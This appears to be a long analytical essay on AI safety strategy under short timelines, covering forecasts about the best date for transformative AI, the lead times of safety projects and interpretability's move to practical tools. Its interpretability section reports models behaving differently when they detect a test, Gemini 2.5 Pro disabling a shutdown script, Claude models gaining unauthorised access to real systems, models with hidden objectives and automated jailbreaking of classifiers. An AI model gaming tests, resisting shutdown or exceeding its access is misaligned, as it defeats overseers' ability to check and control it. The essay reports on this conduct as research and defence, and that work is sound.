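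Taylor's reasoning about concentrated power shows why the middle date, 2035, does best. If AI arrives in 2027, she thinks the United States has an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, with a 22% risk that a small group then seizes control. Together these contribute about 19 percentage points of risk. She gives China a 10% chance of the same advantage, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it succeeds, which adds another five points. If AI arrives in 2045, the American contribution falls to about two points but the Chinese contribution rises to 25. If it arrives in 2035, she expects both contributions to be moderate.

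### How fragile the result is

Taylor and MacAskill published the estimate as a rough research note. They warn that with a slightly different model, or on another day, they could easily have ranked short timelines first. Before the exercise, they thought the longest timelines would probably come out best, but they had not fully appreciated how much China's growing influence would matter. They think their main contribution is the idea that people should count the value of the future at all, rather than the numbers.

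Their caution is justified. Nearly all of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the rows on values and on reflection. If those two rows were the same for both dates, the future would be worth only 4% more in 2035 on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection.

The table also fits poorly with the note's summary, which names extreme concentration of power as the main drawback of short timelines. The row for that danger accounts for a gain of only 5–8% between 2027 and 2035, probably because both of them also lowered their figures for values to allow for less extreme cases, such as 100 people in charge.

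### Who should prepare for which date

On these figures, and ignoring how likely each date is, a person working to prevent a takeover should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by about 30–50% more in that case than in 2035. For example, someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.6 points in 2027.

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet this condition. With little time left, the field would be short of capable people and unable to train many more. By 2035, governments and other funders would also have had longer to notice the problem, so there might be fewer important gaps for one person to fill.

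Funders are in a different position, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars until they have staff. Taylor and MacAskill think funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, when they would have had time to build organisations. A slower period after automation might also let funders pay for safety research by controlled, human-level AI. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can employ as many copies as it can afford, without having to recruit each one. But if the acceleration that Cotra describes keeps compounding, this period could be very short even if automation comes later.

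For people who want to improve the future beyond preventing takeover, the note tentatively recommends focusing on long timelines, such as 2045. Their work is wasted if AI takes over, and Taylor and MacAskill think takeover is less likely on longer timelines because more people will have worked on preventing it and slower progress would give developers more time to use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones. The best counterargument they find is that current AI may be unusually safe because it gains a deep understanding of human values from human text. A later design might lack this advantage.

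They could not tell whether the future itself would be easier to improve on longer timelines. People would understand the problems better, but the safety community would probably have less influence over AI projects than it has now, particularly if governments took charge or China took the lead. The recommendation therefore rests mostly on the chance of avoiding takeover. If that chance were 60% in 2027 and 90% in 2045, the same improvement to the future would be worth 1.5 times as much in 2045. But if it were already 90% in 2027, the improvement could be worth at most about 11% more at any later date. The case for focusing on long timelines is therefore much stronger for people who fear a takeover if AI comes soon.

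Delaney also recommends that people specialise according to their position. Staff at leading AI developers and people in key government roles should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all share the same forecast. In the note's examples, outreach to students and support for candidates for junior political office are more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the people involved need time to reach senior positions. Building up AI safety in China also takes years, and Chinese attitudes are more likely to matter if AI arrives later. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives in 2027.

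A commenter on Delaney's post wanted a grid of such judgements, with kinds of work as rows and timelines as columns. Work that scored well in every column would suit people who are very unsure when AI will arrive. Of the work Delaney mentions, policy work aimed at the US government comes closest, since he thinks it matters on nearly all timelines.

### With 2027 only weeks away

People preparing for the 2027 case had almost two years when Forethought published the note, and now have little more than one. The case has become more probable, but most people have less leverage in it than they did then.

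Lifland and colleagues recently moved their forecasts to 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz worries that some people are now overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

It is now too late to finish a new 18-month project by the end of 2027. Suppose the probability of the 2027 case has doubled since January, but a typical researcher's leverage in it has fallen by two-thirds because only the quickest projects still count. That researcher should now give the case a third less weight than in January. An employee who decides what an AI company's agents may do unmonitored has lost little leverage and should give it almost twice as much weight as in January. The same news can therefore be a reason for one person to work only on the 2027 case and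 for another to stop preparing for it.

Jurkovic believes most non-technical people can still help by trying to bring about a pause. Forethought's scenarios treat the date of automation as given, whereas a pause would delay it. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% with automation in 2027 and 80% with automation in 2035, a delay from 2027 to 2035 would make the future worth 1.7 times as much on Taylor's figures and 2.1 times on MacAskill's.

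A deliberate eight-year delay would probably achieve less than that. Taylor and MacAskill expect slower progress if AI arrives late, partly because the lateness would be due to AI being hard to improve. A pause would not make AI any harder to improve, so progress might be just as sudden when the pause ended.

Theft could also weaken one of the advantages of AI arriving early. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method, and perhaps the model itself. Taylor gave China only a 10% chance of a decisive advantage if AI arrives in 2027. If theft raised this to 30% and lowered the United States' chance by the same amount, the future would be worth about 1.4 times as much with arrival in 2035 as with arrival in 2027, up from 1.31 times. But theft might instead leave the two countries so evenly matched that neither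 could dominate.

For people who can still help in 2027, option value is a stronger argument than it was, because they would have to put slow work aside for only a year. An organisation that grows by 10–25% a year ends up 9–20% smaller on any later date if its founders start a year late. But they may find an equally urgent reason to postpone it again the next year, and after five such years the organisation would be 38–67% smaller. Anyone who puts slow work aside should therefore decide now when to reconsider and what evidence would send them back to it. Some people, such as a civil servant who leaves a promising career, may be unable to return even after a year.

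### What evidence could settle the dispute

Evidence about how much good an extra person could do has to come from the safety work itself. If AI research were automated in 2027, that would show only that the short forecasts were right.

Greenblatt's claim about transfer is the easiest to test. A funder could take projects from 2022 and 2023 that assumed short timelines and count how many of their results people still use. It could also check what slow projects from the same years had produced after 12 months. Greenblatt would probably be wrong if most of the short-timeline results had gone out of date with the models they were about, while the slow projects had by then produced useful papers or trained people who moved to urgent work.

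Delaney suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline. If the analysis used realistic finishing dates, it would show which timelines people are neglecting. Records of rejected grants could also test Forethought's advice to funders. If funders often lack good short-timeline projects, the field is short of people. If they reject strong proposals because the money has run out, more funding could help on short timelines too.

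It is harder to learn whether faster progress is more dangerous, because nobody can observe the same year with both fast and slow progress. Researchers could compare how companies behave when releases are close together and when they are further apart. If companies shorten testing and leave known faults unrepaired during the busiest periods, that would support the view that short timelines are riskier, but it would not show whether one more researcher could reduce the extra risk.

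The rows on values and reflection are the hardest to check because they concern how people will behave decades from now. Taylor and MacAskill both rank 2035 first, even though Taylor's estimates of the future's value are at least about four times MacAskill's, but their agreement is weak evidence because they worked on the question together. A few dozen people could fill in the same table without seeing one another's answers. If some of their ratios for 2035 and 2027 were above 1 and others below, the value of the future would give nobody a reason to prefer either date.

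## How long different kinds of work take to have an effect

Every estimate of whether a project will have an effect in time depends on its lead time, which people usually guess. Recorded dates are a better guide, and most kinds of AI safety work have at least one case with a known start date and a known or planned date when it takes effect. People rarely publish the start date of a project they later abandoned, so these cases are mostly successes and probably faster than average.

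### Safety goals inside one company

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing safety goals with target dates. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) describes the public dates as a "forcing function" that helps its departments work together. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and had only moderate confidence in meeting it because it was a research problem. It completed the goal on 6 October, after 229 days, or 72% of the time allowed.

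Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a test in which the automated system and the bounty hunters tackled the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 contests and matched it in the other.

Anthropic chose the goal, ran the test and judged the result itself. The comparison covered only biological weapons, although the goal also included chemical weapons. The team already had a technical approach in mind and didn't need permission from outsiders, so an independent group doing the same work would probably take longer.

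In a second case, on monitoring, Anthropic set out in April to build a prototype by 30 September that could check whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. This would make it easier to catch an attacker who had secretly altered the model. The company met the deadline and also began signing all the text its models produce internally, which has so far caught one harmless glitch. It took about six months to go from setting the goal to company-wide use.

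Companies can drop measures as quickly as they adopt them. Anthropic began checking samples of its training data against Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely.

Anthropic's other goals had mixed results. A study of what extreme security would involve slipped from May to September because the company moved people to more basic security improvements, and the study largely left out physical controls. Anthropic retired its goal on the Constitution after testing its own arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it had intended. It chose projects, wrote an internal report and published policy proposals on time or within about a week, but those goals were easier to control.

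Outside evaluations can be just as quick. METR published its assessment of Anthropic 12 weeks after its staff arrived, though the company's response may take much longer.

The largest open security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The roadmap also calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, the company's AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. On these dates, the security improvements could arrive months after they are needed.

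### Security against the strongest states

The fifth and highest of RAND's security levels should withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn doubts that companies could reach that level within two to three years, and the evidence so far mostly supports him.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, data-centre operators and security specialists, began work in March 2025. That May, its co-leader Thiergart (2025) said in *Security* that it aimed to make level five possible for American AI companies within three years, ideally sooner. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the target as 2028/2029. A company that had prepared by then could switch to level five within six months of deciding to.

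Their draft deals first with the parts that take years:

- **Buildings** need shielding against signals that leak from equipment, and controlled entrances that stop one person from following another in.
- **Chips** must protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Current commercial chips fall short, and companies have to approach chip makers while designs are still open.
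- **Staff** need five levels of vetting, and private companies may be unable to vet people well enough without government help.

Another part has no reliable date because nobody yet knows how to dependably detect attacks hidden in outside data. These attacks can target the models that learn from the data, so the draft requires companies to isolate and screen it while research continues.

Securing data centres that only run finished models may take less time than the rest of the job. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies can already build level-five centres of this kind with proven technology. But these centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. They are much less suitable for a company that is automating its own research, because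 its models and code change constantly.

Anthropic's view also changed quickly once it started work. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, tested how much these slowed people down, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Some estimates of long lead times may be too pessimistic because nobody has tried the work yet.

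Rivals can steal the methods for building models as well as the models themselves. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect that some protective measures might need government support and years of preparation.

### Laws

The European Union's AI Act shows that a large law can take more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* dates the European Commission's proposal to 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The member governments did not agree on their own position until December 2022, and they reached a deal with the European Parliament a year later. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024).

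Most of the EU AI Act's rules started later still. The European Commission's *Regulatory framework proposal on Artificial Intelligence* gives August 2025 as the start date for the rules on general-purpose AI, the category that includes models such as Claude and GPT. That was more than four years after the Act was proposed.

Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were due to follow in August 2026. They depended on technical standards that set out how companies can comply and what authorities should check. The European Commission requested these from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023, but the bodies missed the August 2025 deadline. On 19 November 2025, the Commission therefore proposed delaying the rules until December 2027, as Euronews (2025) reported.

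The postponement became law much faster. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the original rules would have applied. The EU can evidently change a law in about eight months when it faces a deadline, although amending an existing law is easier than writing a new one.

An American state can be quicker. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, Governor Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But Wiener had introduced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which Newsom vetoed. Counting from that bill, the process took almost two years.

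The failed bill may still have made the second one quicker, since its supporters had already worked through many of the arguments. That helps mainly people who expect to have several more years, enough time for another attempt.

### Training new researchers

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has better outcome data than most training programmes. In 2024 its main programme lasted ten weeks, and some fellows stayed for another four months. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who stayed on from April to July.

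About five months later, 18 of them answered questions about their careers. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. Someone could therefore start the programme and be working full-time in the field less than a year later.

Taking a job in AI safety does not in itself change what developers do, but the extension also led to research. About three-quarters of its fellows published something, such as a paper, a blog post or code. Most felt they had only begun to build momentum during the first ten weeks. Cutting such a programme short to save time could therefore lose much of its value.

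For many fellows, the slowest step was finding a job. Almost all wanted to join an existing safety organisation, but there were too few openings, and some employers wanted three to five years of experience. Visa problems kept others away from the main research centres. The organisers found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so.

Figures from a wider group look better. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey of the first four programmes, 49% of respondents were working on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research. Fewer than half of alumni replied to the survey. MATS says 80% of those who graduated before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research.

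None of this shows how many participants would have entered the field anyway. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, which made around 120 offers, and applicants who do well in such a competition have other ways into the field. MATS (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which alumni said the programme had strengthened their CV almost as often as they said it had improved their skills, so much of its effect may come from employers trusting its alumni more.

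That survey also suggests a delay between training and published research. About three-quarters of respondents from earlier groups had published something since MATS, compared with just over a third of those from the two latest groups. The groups were small and alumni chose whether to answer, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A doctorate takes longer. Fellows described it as a commitment of three to four years, and Lawsen's example assumed six. It can still produce useful research early, as Collin Burns's did. Of those who answered the follow-up to the 2024 extension, 22% were pursuing one. With a two-year median timeline, a five-year doctorate keeps 18% of its value if everything depends on the finished degree, and 34% if half the value comes from a paper at the end of year two.

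### Student groups

Many of the students whom university groups introduce to AI safety won't finish their training for years. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written in 2025 by an organiser, recommends favouring graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute meaningfully within two to three years. It argues that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of remote jobs.

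One proposal was for groups to run selective courses and small gatherings instead of large events. Technically skilled students who couldn't contribute to research within three years might move to AI governance, where there was less to learn first. They could start by answering a government's request for public comments, a focused task that would also test whether policy suits them.

Two commenters disagreed with parts of this. One argued that undergraduates would often be the better choice for a two-year deadline, because people with little experience had produced some of the field's best work. The other regretted the time they spent founding a student club and thought direct work had achieved more. The author partly agreed with the second commenter, and advised organisers not to give up full-time research to run a group. Neither the author nor the commenters had data on outcomes, so a comparison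 of former members' careers would be more useful than further advice.

The two-to-three-year limit is now out of date. Someone who joined a group in January 2025 and needed that long would be ready between January 2027 and January 2028, about when Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher. Under the same limit, someone joining today could take until the end of 2029 to be ready. A group that still wants to contribute before the end of 2027 has to look for people who can be ready within a year.

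The advice also recommended keeping written instructions and training successors in case timelines are longer than expected, because restarting a defunct group is much harder than handing over an active one. This takes organisers little time and preserves the group for later students.

### New research fields

Ord gives the example of the field of AI governance, which took about ten years to grow from almost nothing to hundreds of people. Infra-Bayesianism is six years old, and companies still can't use it.

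The SL5 Task Force grew far faster. It had about 40 people after two months, and within a year it had 100 in its technical group and had published its draft standard. But it recruited people who already worked in security, and a field that has to develop its own ideas and train its own experts can't grow that way.

The slowest step in building a research field is usually training people who can teach and supervise others. A field that stops after three years may leave a few experts and some clearly stated problems, which could help if AI takes up the research later. It won't leave the large group of independent specialists that makes a mature field useful to governments.

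### What the plan of 2024 delivered

A retrospective posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026 allows a comparison of several kinds of work over the same two years. In *Have we already lost?* (2026), its author sets out the plan that many people in AI safety were following in mid-2024:

1. Gain time, mainly by persuading companies to promise that they would stop if tests showed their models were dangerous.
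2. Build AI that could double or triple researchers' output, and keep it safe with methods that only had to work up to that level.
3. Use its help to solve the remaining technical and policy problems.

The third step received the least effort. Even so, the author thinks the community largely carried out the plan by investing heavily in Anthropic, testing models and developing methods that worked on current systems. One commenter thought this was really the plan of people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others had been working on alternatives.

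The companies' promises proved weak. Most other developers adopted looser policies than Anthropic, and Anthropic later loosened its own. Many governance and policy plans also failed, and the first part of *Have we already lost?* admits that its author was naive about them in 2024. The second part adds that the American administration openly opposes AI safety and has opposed or revoked many of the domestic measures the author had found encouraging. None of the most ambitious technical programmes, which tried to solve large parts of alignment rigorously, had produced major results.

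Practical work on current models did better. The third part reports that alignment and control methods had kept working at higher levels of capability than some had expected. Most government institutes and company safety teams had survived, and many had grown. Anthropic had become competitive with OpenAI despite having less computing power.

The author still considered models' written reasoning fairly honest and useful for monitoring, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

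Two years was too short to show that the ambitious programmes would fail, but anyone who needed results by 2026 was right not to depend on them. The companies' promises were quick to obtain but easy to weaken, so an estimate of a project's value should include how long its effect is likely to last.

Anthropic now employs most of the field's skilled workers. The author doesn't think this is clearly bad in itself, but regrets that the AI safety community no longer really exists independently of the company. One commenter called that an exaggeration, because many safety organisations are not part of Anthropic. Others discussed whether only people close to a leading company can still make a difference. One thought this was wrong for governance and public opinion but plausible for technical research, and another noted that most worrying behaviours don't appear in small models. People may be drawn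 to Anthropic partly because projects there have short lead times. Its staff took six months to get from a goal to company-wide signing, while an outsider with the same idea would first have needed access and a willing manager.

### The lead times compared

Times for projects that are still running are targets.

| Kind of work | Case | Time to effect | Slowest step | What is left if it stops early |
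|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | METR at Anthropic, August to November 2026 | 12 weeks to publication | The company's response | Findings already shared with staff |
| Monitoring inside a company | Signing model outputs, April to September 2026 | 6 months | Probably fitting it to live systems | A prototype |
| Dated research goal | Automated search for jailbreaks, February to October 2026 | 7½ months | Probably collecting human results for comparison | Newly found jailbreaks to fix |
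| Top-level security | SL5 Task Force, March 2025 to 2028/2029 | About 3–5 years | Buildings, chips and staff vetting | Basic improvements and prototypes |
| US state law | SB 53, January 2025 to January 2026 | 1 year, or almost 2 from SB 1047 | Agreement with the governor | A draft and experienced supporters |
| EU law | AI Act, April 2021 to August 2025 for general-purpose AI | Over 4 years, and over 6½ for high-risk uses | Negotiation, then technical standards | Drafts, but no binding rules |
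| Short training programme | MATS with extension, early 2024 to December 2024 | About 11 months to a job | Finding a post | Research, skills and contacts |
| Doctorate | Collin Burns, influential research in the second year | 2 years to that research, 3–6 to a degree | Completing the degree | Finished papers |
| Student group | The 2025 advice | 2–3 years | Students' training | Contacts and the organisers' skills |
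| Research field | AI governance, about 2016 to 2026 | About 10 years to hundreds of people | Training people who can train others | A few experts and clearer problems |

With a two-year median timeline, the chance of being in time falls from 71% for a one-year project to 3% for a ten-year one.

Short timelines hurt work on top-level security the most. Research fields take longer to build, but companies need the strongest security by the time AI automates their research, which is one of the earliest deadlines. Adding security after someone has stolen the model can't undo the theft. Much of the work is also useful only when complete, because an attacker can target whatever remains weak, whether that is the building, the chips or the staff vetting.

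Large laws and new fields come next. At first, work on them mostly produces drafts and trained people. These may help with a later attempt, but they don't restrain an AI company in the meantime. A law on employment can still be useful after AI research is automated, so delay reduces its value less than it reduces the value of a law on how companies conduct that research.

A doctorate takes years to finish, but the student's work can have an effect sooner if it is useful from the start. Student groups can also produce early results when their members already do research or answer government consultations, but a group that mostly introduces first-year students to the subject is slow to have an effect. Basic security improvements can help immediately, even though they belong to a programme that may run until 2029, so a company should finish them before starting work that helps only once a new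 building opens.

### What AI can speed up

Anthropic's red-teaming project is the clearest example of AI saving time. The automated system needed 24 to 48 hours for work that took people weeks to months in bounty programs. The whole project still took seven and a half months, because people had to build the system and compare its results with human ones. The bounties used in the comparison ran for almost five months. Later tests should be much faster now that the system exists.

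This advantage depends on how much of a project AI can do. Suppose a monitoring tool takes 12 months to build, ten of them spent on research and coding. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the project takes three months. Now suppose a secure data centre takes three years to build, and AI can speed up only the six months of design work. If AI does the design ten times as fast, the project still takes about two years and seven months.

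AI can speed up drafting laws more than it can speed up agreeing on them. It can draft a bill or summarise thousands of comments in hours, but it couldn't have made EU governments agree on the AI Act, and it can't end a dispute in a standards committee whose members want different rules. Better drafts may save some time by giving negotiators less to argue about, but no one has measured how much.

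The time training takes to have an effect is harder to judge. AI can explain unfamiliar mathematics and fix a beginner's code, which should help people contribute sooner. But it doesn't shorten the wait for a visa, and employers still have to decide whether they trust a newcomer's judgement. If AI takes over the simple tasks that beginners used to practise on, gaining that trust could take longer.

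AI also brings the deadline closer when it speeds up AI research. If the median timeline is four years, a three-year project has a 59% chance of being in time. If AI halves both the project's length and the median timeline, the chance stays at 59%. If AI halves only the median timeline, and the project still takes three years because it depends on a building or a new chip, the chance falls to 35%.

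## What happened when interpretability turned to near-term uses

Interpretability research, which tries to understand what happens inside a neural network, is the best-documented case of a slow research programme facing short timelines. Two leading teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, spent years on a goal they knew would take a long time to reach. Both have since turned towards more practical work and publicly explained why.

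### The original aim

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and turns those back into text. The steps in between emerge during training, and nobody designs them. Mechanistic interpretability began as an attempt to break these steps down and describe all of them in terms people can understand.

Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes how a Claude model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The concept "Dallas" activates "Texas", which then helps activate "Austin". Researchers call a chain like this a circuit, and Amodei expected a single model to contain millions of them.

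The main obstacle was superposition. A model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described solving superposition as the foundation for the rest of Anthropic's programme.

Researchers' main tool for the job was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will match one concept that a person can recognise. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

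Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably reveal faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within 5 to 10 years, but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If the median forecast for such AI is two years away, even five years would probably be too long to wait for the scan.

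Amodei wanted to improve those odds by speeding up interpretability research and gaining more time for it. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he urged other companies to invest more in it. He also hoped that chip export controls would give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability mature.

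### DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team was the first of the two to announce a change. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations and how few features they used. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a better score meant, because perfect reconstruction was unrealistic and nobody knew how much error a useful tool could have.

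Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replaced the activations at one layer of a model with the best available reconstruction, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits would mean replacing activations at several layers at once, which could make the predictions even worse. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied at the time that it was hard to convert the drop in performance into computing power well, and that the tool might be useful anyway.

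DeepMind's team learned more from practical tests. In one, the team predicted that because people could understand what a probe built from a few sparse-autoencoder features was responding to, it would handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget chosen knowledge.

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at the company found a pattern in the model's activations associated with awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran, a relatively simple technique called steering. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%.

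The best pattern came from comparing the model's activations on just two contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. Steering removed only part of the model's awareness, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. It could also be lower, because steering can have side effects that make a model behave worse.

DeepMind's team still found sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers working with the team found features that seem to show whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or thing. By strengthening these features, they could make the model invent answers or respond "I don't know" to easy questions. The team concluded that the technique had some value but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

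### Choosing problems and measuring progress

DeepMind's researchers now begin with a theory of change and pick one problem on the way to the final goal. They then look for a proxy task, a test on today's models that measures progress on that problem. A good proxy task is one where success would change their minds. For instance, they want future alignment tests to be trustworthy, which requires that models not behave differently when tested. The proxy task is to take a current model that behaves differently when tested and try to stop it from doing so.

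The interpretability researchers prefer problems where their experience of working inside models gives them an advantage, but even then they try the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its chain of thought. The model had been told to finish a set of mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they never had to examine its activations.

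Researchers can still follow their curiosity, usually with a limit of about two weeks to find signs that a direction is working. If they can't eventually find a proxy task that their insight helps with, they should move on.

A proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would score very well on some tests but miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more broadly that researchers will keep whatever beats methods that take fewer resources on a practical measure, and drop work that improves understanding. Badly chosen tasks do carry this risk, but a task can also measure understanding directly. In a game that Anthropic designed, one team secretly trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams had to work out what was causing its odd behaviour. The organisers knew the right answer, so they could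 judge the explanations.

Lindsey's team works differently, exploring interesting questions freely and using an objective task mainly as a final check. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when someone wondered what would happen if the team steered the model towards believing it was in real use. DeepMind's leading example of the value of proxy tasks therefore came from a team that doesn't usually choose them in advance. Nanda and colleagues attribute the team's success partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where almost any investigation may turn up something interesting. Most researchers outside the companies lack that access, so they have more reason to follow DeepMind's rules.

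Short timelines were only part of DeepMind's reasoning. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values results within two to five, but it would want frequent practical tests even if artificial general intelligence were 20 years away. Sparse autoencoders had failed some practical tests, which would have been a reason to work less on them whatever the timeline.

### Why Anthropic's priorities changed

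Timing matters more in Anthropic's account. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues some basic research on how models think and how they apply what they learn in training to new situations.

One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard in Claude Mythos 5.2 as well as in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

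The other main reason is that Anthropic has real misbehaviour to investigate. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing, and a fourth that AISI reported. The company blamed weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A log can show what a model did, but investigators also want to know why, and evidence from the model's activations can help them choose between explanations.

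If the median timeline is two years, a six-month project has an 84% chance of finishing in time, and an 18-month project has a 59% chance. A project started now that took the longest time in Lindsey's range would finish in June 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. Even Anthropic's new plan could therefore be partly too slow.

### Turning activations into text

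The most striking of the newer tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced in May. It translates activations into ordinary sentences, using three copies of the same language model:

1. Researchers run text through the first copy, which they leave unchanged, and record its activations.
2. The second copy receives one of these activations and writes a description of it.
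3. The third copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The description has to carry the information from one copy to the other, so a vague description should produce a poor reconstruction. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models studied.

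In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that the model suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. The low figure in conversations suggests that the tool doesn't add false signs of suspicion to every description. But test material often looks artificial, and the copy of the model that writes the descriptions might pick up on that by itself.

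Anthropic also tried the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Automated auditors that had the tool, but not the data used in that training, uncovered the motivation in 12–15% of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even when they had other interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders.

That is a large improvement on a low starting point. If attempts were independent, an auditor who made ten would find the motivation at least once 72–80% of the time. In practice, the auditor would still have to work out which of the ten answers was right, and attempts that use the same tool would probably fail in similar ways.

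The tool's descriptions can be wrong. In one case it reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when the text did not. Anyone can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but they have no text to check when the tool describes a model's private reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

The other limitation is the amount of computation the tool needs. It writes hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments) for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every step of a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens. In May, Anthropic considered this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

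According to Lindsey, by December Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These monitors can help catch problems that others miss, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Moving from a published method to daily use took at most seven months, about as long as the company's other safety projects with known dates. Anthropic's 2027 goal was more demanding because it required reliably detecting most problems.

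### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original aim in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), the same month that DeepMind announced its change. Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, and the picture can be misleading. Full understanding is more like using a proper debugger, which shows what the program is doing, including mistakes the programmer hadn't suspected. It would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming.

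Gao also argues that future AI will probably be very different from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

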